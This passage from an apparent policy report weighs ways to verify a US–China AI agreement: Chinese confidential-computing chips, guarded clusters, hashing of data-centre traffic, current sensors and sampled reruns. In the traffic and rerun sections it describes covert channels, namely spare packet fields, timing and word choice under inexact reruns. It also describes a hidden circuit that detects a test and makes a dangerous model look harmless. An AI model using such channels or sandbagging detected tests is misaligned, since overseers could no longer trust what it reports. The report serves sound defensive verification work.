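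3. **Locking.** A host can normally read an accelerator's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which moves data without involving the processor at the other end. Before decrypting anything, the NPU deletes the address-table entries that give the host this access. If the deletion fails, the chip stops.
4. **Checking the tasks.** The host still supplies the list of operators to run, and it could add one that copies out the weights. The data owner therefore signs the expected sequence in advance. The NPU computes its own signature over the sequence it received and runs the model only if the two match.
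5. **Returning the answers.** The NPU encrypts the output with the data owner's key, overwrites the questions with zeros and only then lets the host reach that part of memory again. The weights stay locked until someone unloads the model or resets the chip.

Dhar and colleagues call the fourth step task attestation. It protects integrity as well as secrecy, because a host that changed the order of the calculations could change the test result.

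An enclave would need to change the design's last step, which gives the data owner the model's full answers, because Baker and colleagues would release only a word or two. The grading program would also have to run on the NPU. Dhar and colleagues do not try to prevent model theft through repeated questions, but they note that a developer could build a limit on the number of questions into the operators.

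The protection adds little time once a model is running. Dhar and colleagues measured a slowdown of generally less than 0.1 percent on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On GPT-Neo, which has only 125 million parameters, the slowdown was 16 percent for an input of 50 tokens (words or word fragments) and 0.91 percent for 2,000. Encryption time grows in proportion to input length, but the model's own computation grows faster, so encryption takes a smaller share of the total time on long inputs. Training a 162-million-parameter model took 0.16 percent longer.

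Loading a model slows down more, taking an extra 0.17 seconds, or 50 to 71 percent, for GPT-Neo. Removing the host's access to a 7-billion-parameter model took about 7 seconds when the prototype handled memory in 4-kilobyte pieces, but one-gigabyte pieces would make this delay negligible. A test with thousands of questions would involve these delays only once.

Size is a much bigger limitation. The prototype protects one NPU, a 910A, whose 32 gigabytes of memory are too little for the 13-billion-parameter model with inputs longer than about 2,000 tokens. Splitting a larger model across chips would usually mean encrypting the traffic between them. The 910A's links carry 60 gigabytes a second, but its processor cores can encrypt at most 6.1. Dhar and colleagues conclude that encrypting this traffic would require dedicated hardware, which they did not build. They also exclude side-channel attacks,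 in which someone infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use, and their security analysis is informal.

### Whether Huawei sells it

The prototype required modified firmware, so an ordinary 910A does not come with Ascend-CC. In a security white paper dated September 18, Huawei (2025) presents a similar system, NPU TEE, as part of its Ascend platform. Like Ascend-CC, it treats the NPU as the boundary of trust and keeps the host's operating system and drivers out of the chip's private memory. The chip clears that memory before switching to another user and can produce an attestation report on its identity and security state.

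Huawei may have drawn on the Zurich research, but its commercial system differs. A "TEE extension component" isolates the memory, and a protected connection can join the NPU to a TEE on Huawei's Kunpeng CPU. The paper's section on Ascend security does not list any chip model with NPU TEE, and a notice at the front states that some of the features described may not be included in what a customer buys. The paper is good evidence that Huawei has developed the technology, but not that a customer can order an Ascend 910C or 950 with it enabled.

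Huawei also describes a way to protect models that run on several chips. Its Privacy and Model Confidential Computing software scrambles the weights, inputs and outputs, which stay scrambled as they cross the links between accelerators. Huawei reports a slowdown of less than 1 percent when the software protects only the inputs and about 5 percent when it also protects the weights. But Huawei explains the scrambling only in outline, so an outsider cannot judge how hard it would be to reverse. The company lists confidential computing across a whole cluster as a future goal.

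### Hygon, Kunpeng and other Chinese designs

Hygon has the longest record in the CPU half of an enclave. Its annual report summary, *海光信息技术股份有限公司2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), lists two product lines: CPUs that run the same x86 instructions as Intel's and AMD's, and accelerators that Hygon calls DCUs. Hygon started the CPU line in 2016 with technology licensed from AMD, according to a broker's report by Fang, Dong and Fang (2025), *海光信息（688041）*. An earlier report, *海光信息（688041.SH）* by Chen, Qian and Chen (2023), identifies that technology as AMD's Zen processor design.

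Hygon's confidential-computing technology, China Security Virtualization (CSV), closely resembles AMD's. The CPU encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, as Alibaba Cloud explains in an article on CSV, but uses Chinese national ciphers. To use CSV on a Hygon 7291 processor, users still turn on SME, AMD's memory-encryption setting, and start Linux with the switch for AMD's SEV, according to a Chinese-language setup guide, *基于runtime-attestation使用机密容器* ("Using confidential containers with runtime attestation").

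The shared design would help American inspectors because researchers have studied SEV for years, but CSV may also share SEV's weaknesses. AMD's first version of SEV encrypted memory but did not stop a hostile host from replaying old encrypted data or moving it to a different address. AMD added protection against this in SEV-SNP, after the generation it licensed to Hygon. Inspectors would have to establish whether the CSV version they were examining had similar protection.

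There is much less evidence for Hygon's accelerators. GMT8 Press' *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (2026) reported in April that Hygon says both its CPUs and its DCUs support confidential computing. This product announcement lacks the technical detail an inspector would need.

Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs use the Arm instruction set. Arm's design for confidential virtual machines is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). When Huawei wrote its white paper, Arm servers on the market lacked full hardware support for CCA, so Huawei built virtCCA, which reproduces CCA's main functions with TrustZone, an older Arm security feature. Huawei documents virtCCA, including remote attestation, for a newer model of the Kunpeng 920. For the Kunpeng 950, Huawei now offers a CCA Kit with attestation and a way to connect accelerators to a confidential virtual machine.

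That last feature, called confidential passthrough, works even with an accelerator that has no confidential computing of its own. Huawei added a guide to it in March 2026. Huawei's *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing* lists the accelerator in the guide as the MX C500, a GPU from the Chinese company MetaX, not Ascend. The Kunpeng CPU blocks the host's software from reaching the card. But an accelerator without a root of trust cannot prove what firmware it is running, and if it cannot encrypt, someone with physical access could tap its connection to the CPU. Passthrough would therefore protect a test better against a dishonest administrator than against a state that controls the building.

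Cambricon, another major Chinese accelerator maker, does not appear to have published documentation for a TEE. Chinese universities have been more active. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) surveys 51 academic and industrial designs for accelerator TEEs, and most of its authors work at Chinese institutions. *CAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends Arm's CCA to GPUs, but Dhar and colleagues classify it as a design for GPUs built into the same chip as the CPU. Adapting it to a data-centre accelerator on a separate card would take more work.

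The table compares the four best-documented Chinese systems with the features an enclave requires. A feature is marked "prototype" if researchers have built it, "described" if the maker has described it without linking it to a chip on sale, and "shipped" if instructions exist for using it on a named chip.

| Required feature | Ascend-CC | Ascend NPU TEE | Hygon CPU with CSV | Kunpeng CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
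| Private key unique to the chip | Prototype | Described | Implied by attestation | Implied by attestation |
| Signed and measured boot | Prototype | Described | Unclear | Described |
| Memory the host cannot read | Prototype | Described | Shipped | Shipped |
| Protected link between CPU and accelerator | Prototype, without a CPU TEE | Described | Unclear | Shipped, but the accelerator may not encrypt |
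| Encrypted links between accelerators | No | Unclear | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Signed attestation report | Prototype | Described | Shipped | Shipped |
| Reference values and revocation list open to both states | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Erasure after the test | Prototype | Described | Unclear | Unclear |

Hygon's DCU would be rated "unclear" on every criterion, and Cambricon has no documented confidential-computing feature to assess. China has usable CPUs for an enclave, but confidential computing on its accelerators is still limited to prototypes and vendor descriptions.

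Outsiders have tested very little of this. Huawei reports that its boot firmware and its security module's software have passed evaluation at levels EAL4 and EAL5+ under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a licensed laboratory checks a product against stated security requirements. Those levels involve a serious review, but only of the parts submitted, not the whole NPU TEE. Alibaba and others have built working services on Hygon's CSV, but that doesn't show that it withstands attack. No one outside Huawei has published an examination of an Ascend system like the one Gu and colleagues made of the H100.

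### How fast the chips are and how many exist

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with 910C specifications from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 128 | 3,200 | 430,000 |
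| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1,600 | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 | 320,000 |
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | 15,800 | 80 | 3,350 | – |

The new 950 is slower than the 910C as measured by TPP. Epoch AI's explanation is that Huawei switched to smaller pieces of silicon, probably because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have had to throw away too many large ones. The 950PR suits the stage when a model reads a prompt, which depends mostly on arithmetic. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has the faster memory needed to write an answer.

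Supply is no obstacle for one enclave. About 128 950DTs would match the arithmetic speed of the 64 H200s assumed earlier and have about twice as much memory in total. They would cost around $2.6 million at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes, and would take 0.04 percent of the year's estimated output. But the full DeepSeek-R1 would have to be split across at least five 950DTs, so the missing evidence on encrypted links between chips matters more than the slower arithmetic.

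Limited supply weakens the argument that Chinese AI will move to Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and says Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice. CNAS's estimate for all Chinese factories combined was less than half Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. The estimates may differ partly because Epoch AI counts chips that Huawei assembles from stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts.

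Huawei is running out of the foreign parts it uses in its Ascend chips. A teardown of the 910C found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026, after which high-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. If Huawei can get only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Many Chinese developers would then still depend on Nvidia chips they already have or rent abroad, so attestation on Ascend would cover only part of their work.

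### How the November rule affects foreign foundries

A Chinese designer might try to avoid SMIC's limits by having a verification chip made at a foreign foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The November 2026 rule makes this harder by tightening the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 after learning that TSMC had made chips that ended up in Huawei accelerators.

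Under the 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that a logic chip made on a process of about 16 nanometres or finer belongs in 3A090.a, the code for the fastest data-centre accelerators, and so needs a licence for China. The foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging and testing company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful accelerator. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors.

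Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule narrows the options for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorised, and that the effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A Chinese designer cannot easily gain authorised status, so it has relied on the transistor count. The rule leaves it fewer ways to use that count, so a foundry is more likely to refuse the order or need a license, even for a modest chip.

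The change will affect Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon less than smaller designers, because they were already on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist that keeps leading foreign foundries from making their advanced chips. A separate security chip that holds keys and signs reports could also escape the presumption, since it does not need such an advanced process. The accelerator itself does need one, and SMIC is well behind TSMC. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

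### Whether American inspectors could rely on a Chinese chip

American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei that Chinese inspectors have with Nvidia. Huawei could keep a copy of each chip's private key, on its own or on the Chinese government's orders, and use it to forge a report that a machine is running a safer model than it really is. A hidden circuit could also record the test questions.

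The risk of using a Chinese accelerator depends on whose model it runs. If the model is Chinese, the US test questions could leak, or the United States could receive a false score. If the model is American, its weights could be stolen, and US companies are unlikely to load them into a chip made by a rival state. Chinese accelerators are therefore mainly useful for testing Chinese models in China, while American models stay on American hardware.

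A public design would reduce some of the distrust. Ascend-CC's published design includes the order in which the chip locks, decrypts and clears its memory, whereas Nvidia describes its system only in outline. Outside experts can look for mistakes in the Huawei design without permission, and the prototype added only about 2,000 lines of code. But a published design does not prove that the factory followed it, so Huawei would also have to open its firmware and let both states compile it.

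The two states could then test the chips together. They could start from *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), a voluntary standard for the security of data-centre AI accelerators published by the Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC). It sets requirements in seven areas, including firmware, interfaces and cryptography, and gives methods for testing them. American specialists could add their own attacks and repeat the Chinese measurements in their own laboratory.

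Some Chinese researchers share the concern about relying on one chip. Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *CCxTrust* that a single hardware root of trust limits users' confidence, and combine the CPU's TEE with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip common in servers. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) describes a similar combination on Hygon processors that outside certificate authorities can check. If both states chose the TPM's maker, forging the server's report would require two stolen keys. However, a TPM cannot monitor what happens inside an accelerator, and running the same test on chips from both countries would give stronger protection.

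Checking for hidden circuits requires a different method, which is to take apart a random sample of the chips. Suppose China delivers 160 accelerators and the inspectors pick 32 at random to take apart, leaving the 128 they need. If China has altered 16 of the 160, the chance that the sample misses all 16 is about 2 percent. If it has altered only one, the chance is 80 percent, and one may be enough, because every chip running part of a model handles data derived from the questions. Buying the chips anonymously from ordinary commercial stock would help, since China could not know which ones to alter. Inspectors could also take Ascend chips apart under the BIS guidance, in which BIS said it would not act against people who obtained one solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing.

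Teardowns cannot show whether Huawei has kept a copy of a chip's private key, however many chips are sampled. An expert with a microscope may find an extra circuit, but copying a key leaves no mark on the chip. The chip could generate its own key while inspectors from both states watched the public half being recorded, but they would still have to trust the circuit that generates it. A stolen key would be less useful if American inspectors sealed the server themselves and connected to it by a short cable in the same room, because a forger would then need to put a second machine between them and the chip without being seen. An inspector in Washington who had only the signed report could not tell whether the chip or another machine with the key had signed it.

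## The case for verifying without confidential accelerators

Licensing chip exports to China, hosting an enclave abroad and using Chinese chips all depend on an accelerator that can seal its memory and sign reports. If inspectors could get the same evidence without one, neither US export rules nor the immaturity of Chinese chips would need to delay an agreement.

Baker and colleagues give this view its best support. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

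1. security features built into AI chips;
2. network taps, which record data passing between machines;
3. sensors that measure chips from outside, combined with reruns of declared work on trusted computers;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence work.

Only the first layer relies on the accelerators' own security features, and even that does not require confidential computing. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself. They consider the chip layer unusually hard to secure, because engineers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. O'Gara and colleagues add that changes to chips take a long time to reach commercial production. Engineers could attach a separate monitoring device to existing accelerators and replace it more cheaply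 if it failed.

Confidential computing can even hinder verification, because a network tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the keys. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that operators might leave confidential mode off in normal use. But they expect that, until research advances substantially, a determined state could get around the external devices too.

### A guarded cluster in place of an enclave

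Without confidential accelerators, the two states still need somewhere to examine secret models. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both states protect physically. The inspecting state supplies and runs the machines in an inner room. The inspected state controls an outer room, blocks radio signals and checks everyone who leaves. The cluster can receive model weights but may output only a short result.

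Such a cluster could serve the main purpose of an enclave. By controlling the machines, the inspectors would protect their test questions and the accuracy of the score. The inspected state would protect the weights by controlling what leaves the cluster. At the end, neither side could safely let the other keep the drives, so they would have to destroy them together.

A guarded cluster cannot produce a report signed by the chip itself, so an official in Washington would have to rely on the inspectors who were in the room.

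The cluster also does not automatically avoid export controls. Inspectors who brought H200s into China for the inner room would need the same permission as for an enclave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) suggests that inspectors could instead rerun work on the same type of chip the developer uses, without trusting it, if they controlled all the information going in and out. China could then supply accelerators it already has. For Nvidia chips, the simplest arrangement would be for the developer to remain the owner and user, since a transfer within China may need its own US license.

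### Recording traffic and rerunning a sample

Cankaya and colleagues designed a way to check what a whole data centre sends and receives. Every cable to the outside world runs through a gateway, which hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The developer stores the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the developer must deliver the matching data to a guarded cluster for a rerun. If the developer has altered the data, the hashes will not match.

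Neither side has to trust the other's processor. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without computing anything, gives each side its own copy of the signal. The developer can then check that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can check that the gateway is working properly. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also overwrites spare fields in the data packets and releases packets on a fixed schedule, because a dishonest operator could otherwise send coded messages through the spare fields or the packet timing.

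The gateway needs network cards or programmable chips, memory and optical parts, but no AI accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not yet tested the full design. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits.

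Inspectors could use the recordings to determine which model a company was running for its users, which they cannot do by testing a model in a separate enclave. To find out how dangerous the model was, they would still have to test it in the guarded cluster.

### Inspections, chip counts and sensors

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the accelerators and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would see the equipment but not the weights or users' data. A count shows how much computing power a state has declared, which an enclave cannot show, but it does not show what a model can do.

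Physical access would also let inspectors limit what the chips can do together. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when training a model together. Engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines such limits with reruns of declared work and cites the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent.

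Other methods would take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research.

Sensors could reveal hidden training without access to the software. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* by clamping a current probe to the power supply of one H200. He recorded the current while the chip was idle or running permitted inference (using a finished model to answer prompts), then trained a detector to flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three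 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results come from one GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters. Kimpson also did not test the disguise that had most often fooled earlier detectors. The sensor can only flag work that looks unfamiliar, so it cannot identify a model or show that a test score is genuine.

Inspectors would have to closely watch the initial recordings used to set the detector's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods of permitted work in those recordings, the detector missed one kind of training running alongside inference. It also raised no extra false alarms to warn an inspector.

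Baker and colleagues think precise results might require a separate sensor for every accelerator, which could mean making and installing millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. To protect secrets, the data centre's owner could take apart a random sample of the sensors, and inspectors could be restricted to reading the recordings on site under supervision.

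### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff might reveal things that no enclave could detect, such as a secret data centre or a plan to deceive inspectors. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large violation could involve many potential witnesses.

Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspecting state has secured. If everyone stays for the same length of time, a whistleblower does not stand out. An employee could read the company's declarations on a supervised computer and say whether they are accurate, without handing over code or weights. This needs little equipment, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use.

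It is much less clear whether interviews would work against a state. A government could limit involvement in a violation to a few loyal people, and automation may reduce the number of staff who need to know about it. Interviews also cannot replace a measured score, because even an honest engineer may not know how a model would perform on secret questions.

### One claim checked in two ways

Suppose a Chinese company says that a cluster of 1,000 accelerators spent a month running only inference on one declared model. To check the claim with trusted hardware, inspectors would need the signed work certificates described earlier from the whole cluster:

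1. The company registers hashes of the model's weights and software.
2. Every accelerator and CPU proves that it is running approved firmware, which the company cannot replace unnoticed.
3. The firmware signs a certificate linking each batch of answers to the weights and prompts that produced it. It also counts the certificates so the company cannot discard any.
4. Inspectors check the certificates and confirm that they account for the month's computing time.

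The inspectors never see the weights or prompts. If the hardware is secure, the certificates cover all the cluster's work, including computations whose results never leave the building. But Nvidia's attestation reports do not cover a month of a chip's work, so the certificates would require new software as well as 1,000 trustworthy chips.

With recorded traffic, the accelerators need no special security features:

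1. Inspectors count the accelerators, look for undeclared cables and install the gateway and cameras. The company registers the same hashes as before.
2. For a month, the gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves, and the company stores the data.
3. Inspectors choose 3,200 records at random. The company sends the matching prompts, answers and settings to the guarded cluster.
4. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the prompts on the declared model and reports whether the answers match.

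If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false record. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 27 percent, and inspectors would need to check about 30,000 records to reach 95 percent. These figures do not depend on how much traffic the cluster handles, so a small guarded cluster could check a much larger one. Rerunning parts of a training run would take far more computing power.

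The rerun also has to reproduce the original answers. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences can change a word. If inspectors tolerate such differences, the company can hide messages in its choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way. At their assumed 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator, a cluster of 1,000 could leak up to 200,000 bits a second. Leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 15 months, but a 100-megabyte file of changes to a model would take just over an hour.

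Exact reruns would close this channel. Baker and colleagues suggest using whole-number arithmetic, which avoids most rounding differences, and rerunning prompts in their original batches. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that DeepSeek released in April 2026 as evidence that exact reruns are practical for large models.

A larger gap is that the gateway records only what crosses the boundary, so the company could train a forbidden model inside the cluster and leave it there. To detect or prevent this, inspectors would need electrical-current sensors, slow links between groups of chips, or taps inside the cluster. They would also need guards and cameras to stop someone from carrying the model out on a drive.

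### What the July 2026 taxonomy concludes

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware under international agreements. They conclude that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should remain feasible even if dangerous models come to need less computing power. Finding hidden data centres would become impractical first.

The researchers measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The table gives their assessment of sites that nobody is trying to hide.

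| H100-equivalents | Power use | Typical cooling equipment | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | No |

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it. They estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable owner. Confidential accelerators would not solve this problem either.

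Their confidence about known chips gives weaker support for verifying without secure accelerators. The monitoring system they consider sufficient includes security features on the chips as well as inspectors, cameras and sensors. They think external devices might cover chips without those features, but leave open whether this would work in every case. Their last resort is to cut a site's power, which would stop all of the site's legitimate work along with the violation.

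The 10,000 figure is based on a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Whose machines and whose guards

Those omissions matter because the substitutes can be very intrusive. Recording traffic, installing sensors and interviewing staff could give a rival state's inspectors access to every large data centre and many of the people who work there, whereas testing a finished model in an enclave requires access to one building. Either government might prefer licensing a few dozen chips to allowing such broad inspections.

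The difference is smaller if the only aim is testing a finished model. A guarded cluster would occupy one building, as would the enclave proposed earlier, and that enclave already needs locks, seals and cameras from both states. Monitoring ordinary work across whole data centres would be intrusive even with secure chips.

A manufacturer could still have tampered with the chips in the guarded cluster. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". A hidden circuit in a Huawei accelerator, for example, might detect a test and make a dangerous model look harmless. The guards could stop the accelerator from sending out secrets, but they could not tell that the test score was wrong.

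Baker and colleagues suggest converting the developer's code to run on the inspectors' own hardware and comparing the results. Inspectors could also imitate the original chip in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would take about 10,000 times the resources of normal operation, so it would work only for very small samples. Using a fast American accelerator for the comparison in China would again require an export license. Inspectors could avoid that by rechecking a small sample on a slower processor that the controls don't cover.

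## How much computing power a verification enclave needs

An enclave of a few dozen chips would be militarily trivial, but one with many thousands might not be. Size also determines whether a site abroad stays below the US license threshold, which allows 757 H100s or H200s, and whether chips already in China would be enough. The number of chips needed depends mostly on which check the enclave runs. One server can test a finished model, while rerunning part of its training can take hundreds of chips.

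### Testing a finished model

The GPUs first have to hold the model in memory. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up about 1,000 gigabytes. The table shows how many chips that requires. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, and the table uses that figure.

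| Chip | Memory per chip (GB) | Chips needed for the weights | Chips in full eight-GPU servers | Total memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 | 11 | 16 | 1,536 |
| H100 | 80 | 13 | 16 | 1,280 |
| H200 | 141 | 8 | 8 | 1,128 |
| B200 | 183 | 6 | 8 | 1,464 |

Eight H200s barely hold the model, leaving 128 gigabytes for the software and a cache of intermediate results for every token in each open conversation. Suppose 100 gigabytes are free for the cache and each token needs 100 kilobytes, which is plausible for a model designed to save memory. The server could then handle 500 conversations of 2,000 tokens at once, but only 10 of 100,000 tokens.

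The number of tests and the time allowed can raise the count well above one server:

servers = total tokens ÷ (tokens per second per server × seconds allowed)

If a server produces 500 tokens a second before any slowdown from confidential mode, it would finish an exam of 10,000 questions with 2,000-token answers, or 20 million tokens in total, in about 11 hours. Asad and Grunseid measured between 195 and 867 tokens a second, depending on prompt length, for a 397-billion-parameter model on eight B200s in standard mode.

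Tests in which the model works through long tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, need far more computing power. Running 1,000 tasks with 20 attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt would use 2 billion tokens. One server would take 46 days. To finish in a week, inspectors would need seven servers, or 56 H200s, close to the 64 assumed for the carve-out.

### How much confidential mode slows the work

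Benchmark results for confidential mode vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that an H100 lost 4 to 8 percent of its throughput when running language models. The loss was smaller with longer inputs and larger batches. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an H200 running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger loss on one H100 in Google's cloud. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15 and 17 percent for the two models tested. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides the difference by the slower, confidential speed. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. The paper recommends reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity on similar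 machines.

The table gives each loss as a share of normal throughput.

| Source | GPUs | Model and setting | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software, 64 simultaneous requests | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, compressed, modified software, up to 32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% |
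| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | 14% |

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, trace most of the single-GPU loss to software. In confidential mode, each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. Software that sends a separate command for every small calculation adds this delay hundreds of times per step. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the researchers recorded the commands in advance and sent them as one, that figure fell to 1.04.

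The other large slowdown comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. Standard software does this while the GPU starts on the next token, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker process, which removed nearly all of the delay. Both states would have to review these changes before using them in an enclave.

When a model runs on several GPUs, the encrypted links between them cause a slowdown that software cannot remove. The effect is greatest while the model processes the prompt, so a test with long prompts and one-word answers loses a larger share of its speed than one with long answers. The test with one-word answers may still finish sooner because it produces far fewer tokens.

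These losses change the seven-server example only moderately. With a 3 percent loss, seven servers still finish within the week. A 15 percent loss raises the number needed to eight servers, or 64 H200s, and a 39 percent loss raises it to 11 servers, or 88 H200s.

### Rerunning part of a training run

Testing a finished model cannot show how the developer trained it. To check a declared training run, inspectors could take a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), repeat the next stretch of training on the declared data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that they would repeat only selected segments because a full rerun would take as much computing as the original.

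Take a run of 10^26 operations, the level above which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model to the government. The time needed to rerun part of it is:

time = operations to repeat ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, 757 H100s would perform about 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second. One percent of the run is 10^24 operations, which would take them 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days.

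| Chips | Peak 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | Time for 1% of the run | Time for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s or H200s | 989 | 39 days | 4 days |
| 333 B200s | 2,250 | 39 days | 4 days |
| 757 H20s | 148 | 258 days | 26 days |
| 64 H200s | 989 | 457 days | 46 days |

The first two rows match because the US threshold limits total arithmetic speed, so a host abroad gains no speed by choosing B200s over H100s. H20s are much less suitable, because it would take about 5,060 of them to match 757 H100s.

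The 40 percent figure is slightly conservative. Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly achieve around 50 percent in training, which would cut 39 days to 31. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, the chips could work up to twice as fast. The estimates exclude the time to load checkpoints and any slowdown from confidential mode.

Published estimates of that slowdown differ even more for training than for testing. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, emulated encrypted links between four GPUs. Training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, because the GPUs exchange updates in many small messages that each need encrypting and checking at both ends. Combining the messages into larger ones reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to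 a factor of 3.03.

The B200 encrypts its links in hardware and slows down much less. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 13 percent longer at 16 bits and 24 percent longer at 8 bits. With a 13 percent slowdown, the 39-day rerun would take about 44 days, compared with almost four months with a threefold slowdown.

### How much of the run to repeat

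Inspectors may not need to repeat as much as 1 percent of the training. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies the sampling formula for recorded traffic to training segments. If the developer has fabricated 10 percent of the segments, checking 29 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fabrication. If only 1 percent are fabricated, inspectors need to check 299 for the same chance.

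The formula sets the number of segments but not their length, so shorter segments save a great deal of computing but require more checkpoints. The table assumes a trillion-parameter model and checkpoints of 12 bytes per parameter, which include the weights and the training algorithm's running averages.

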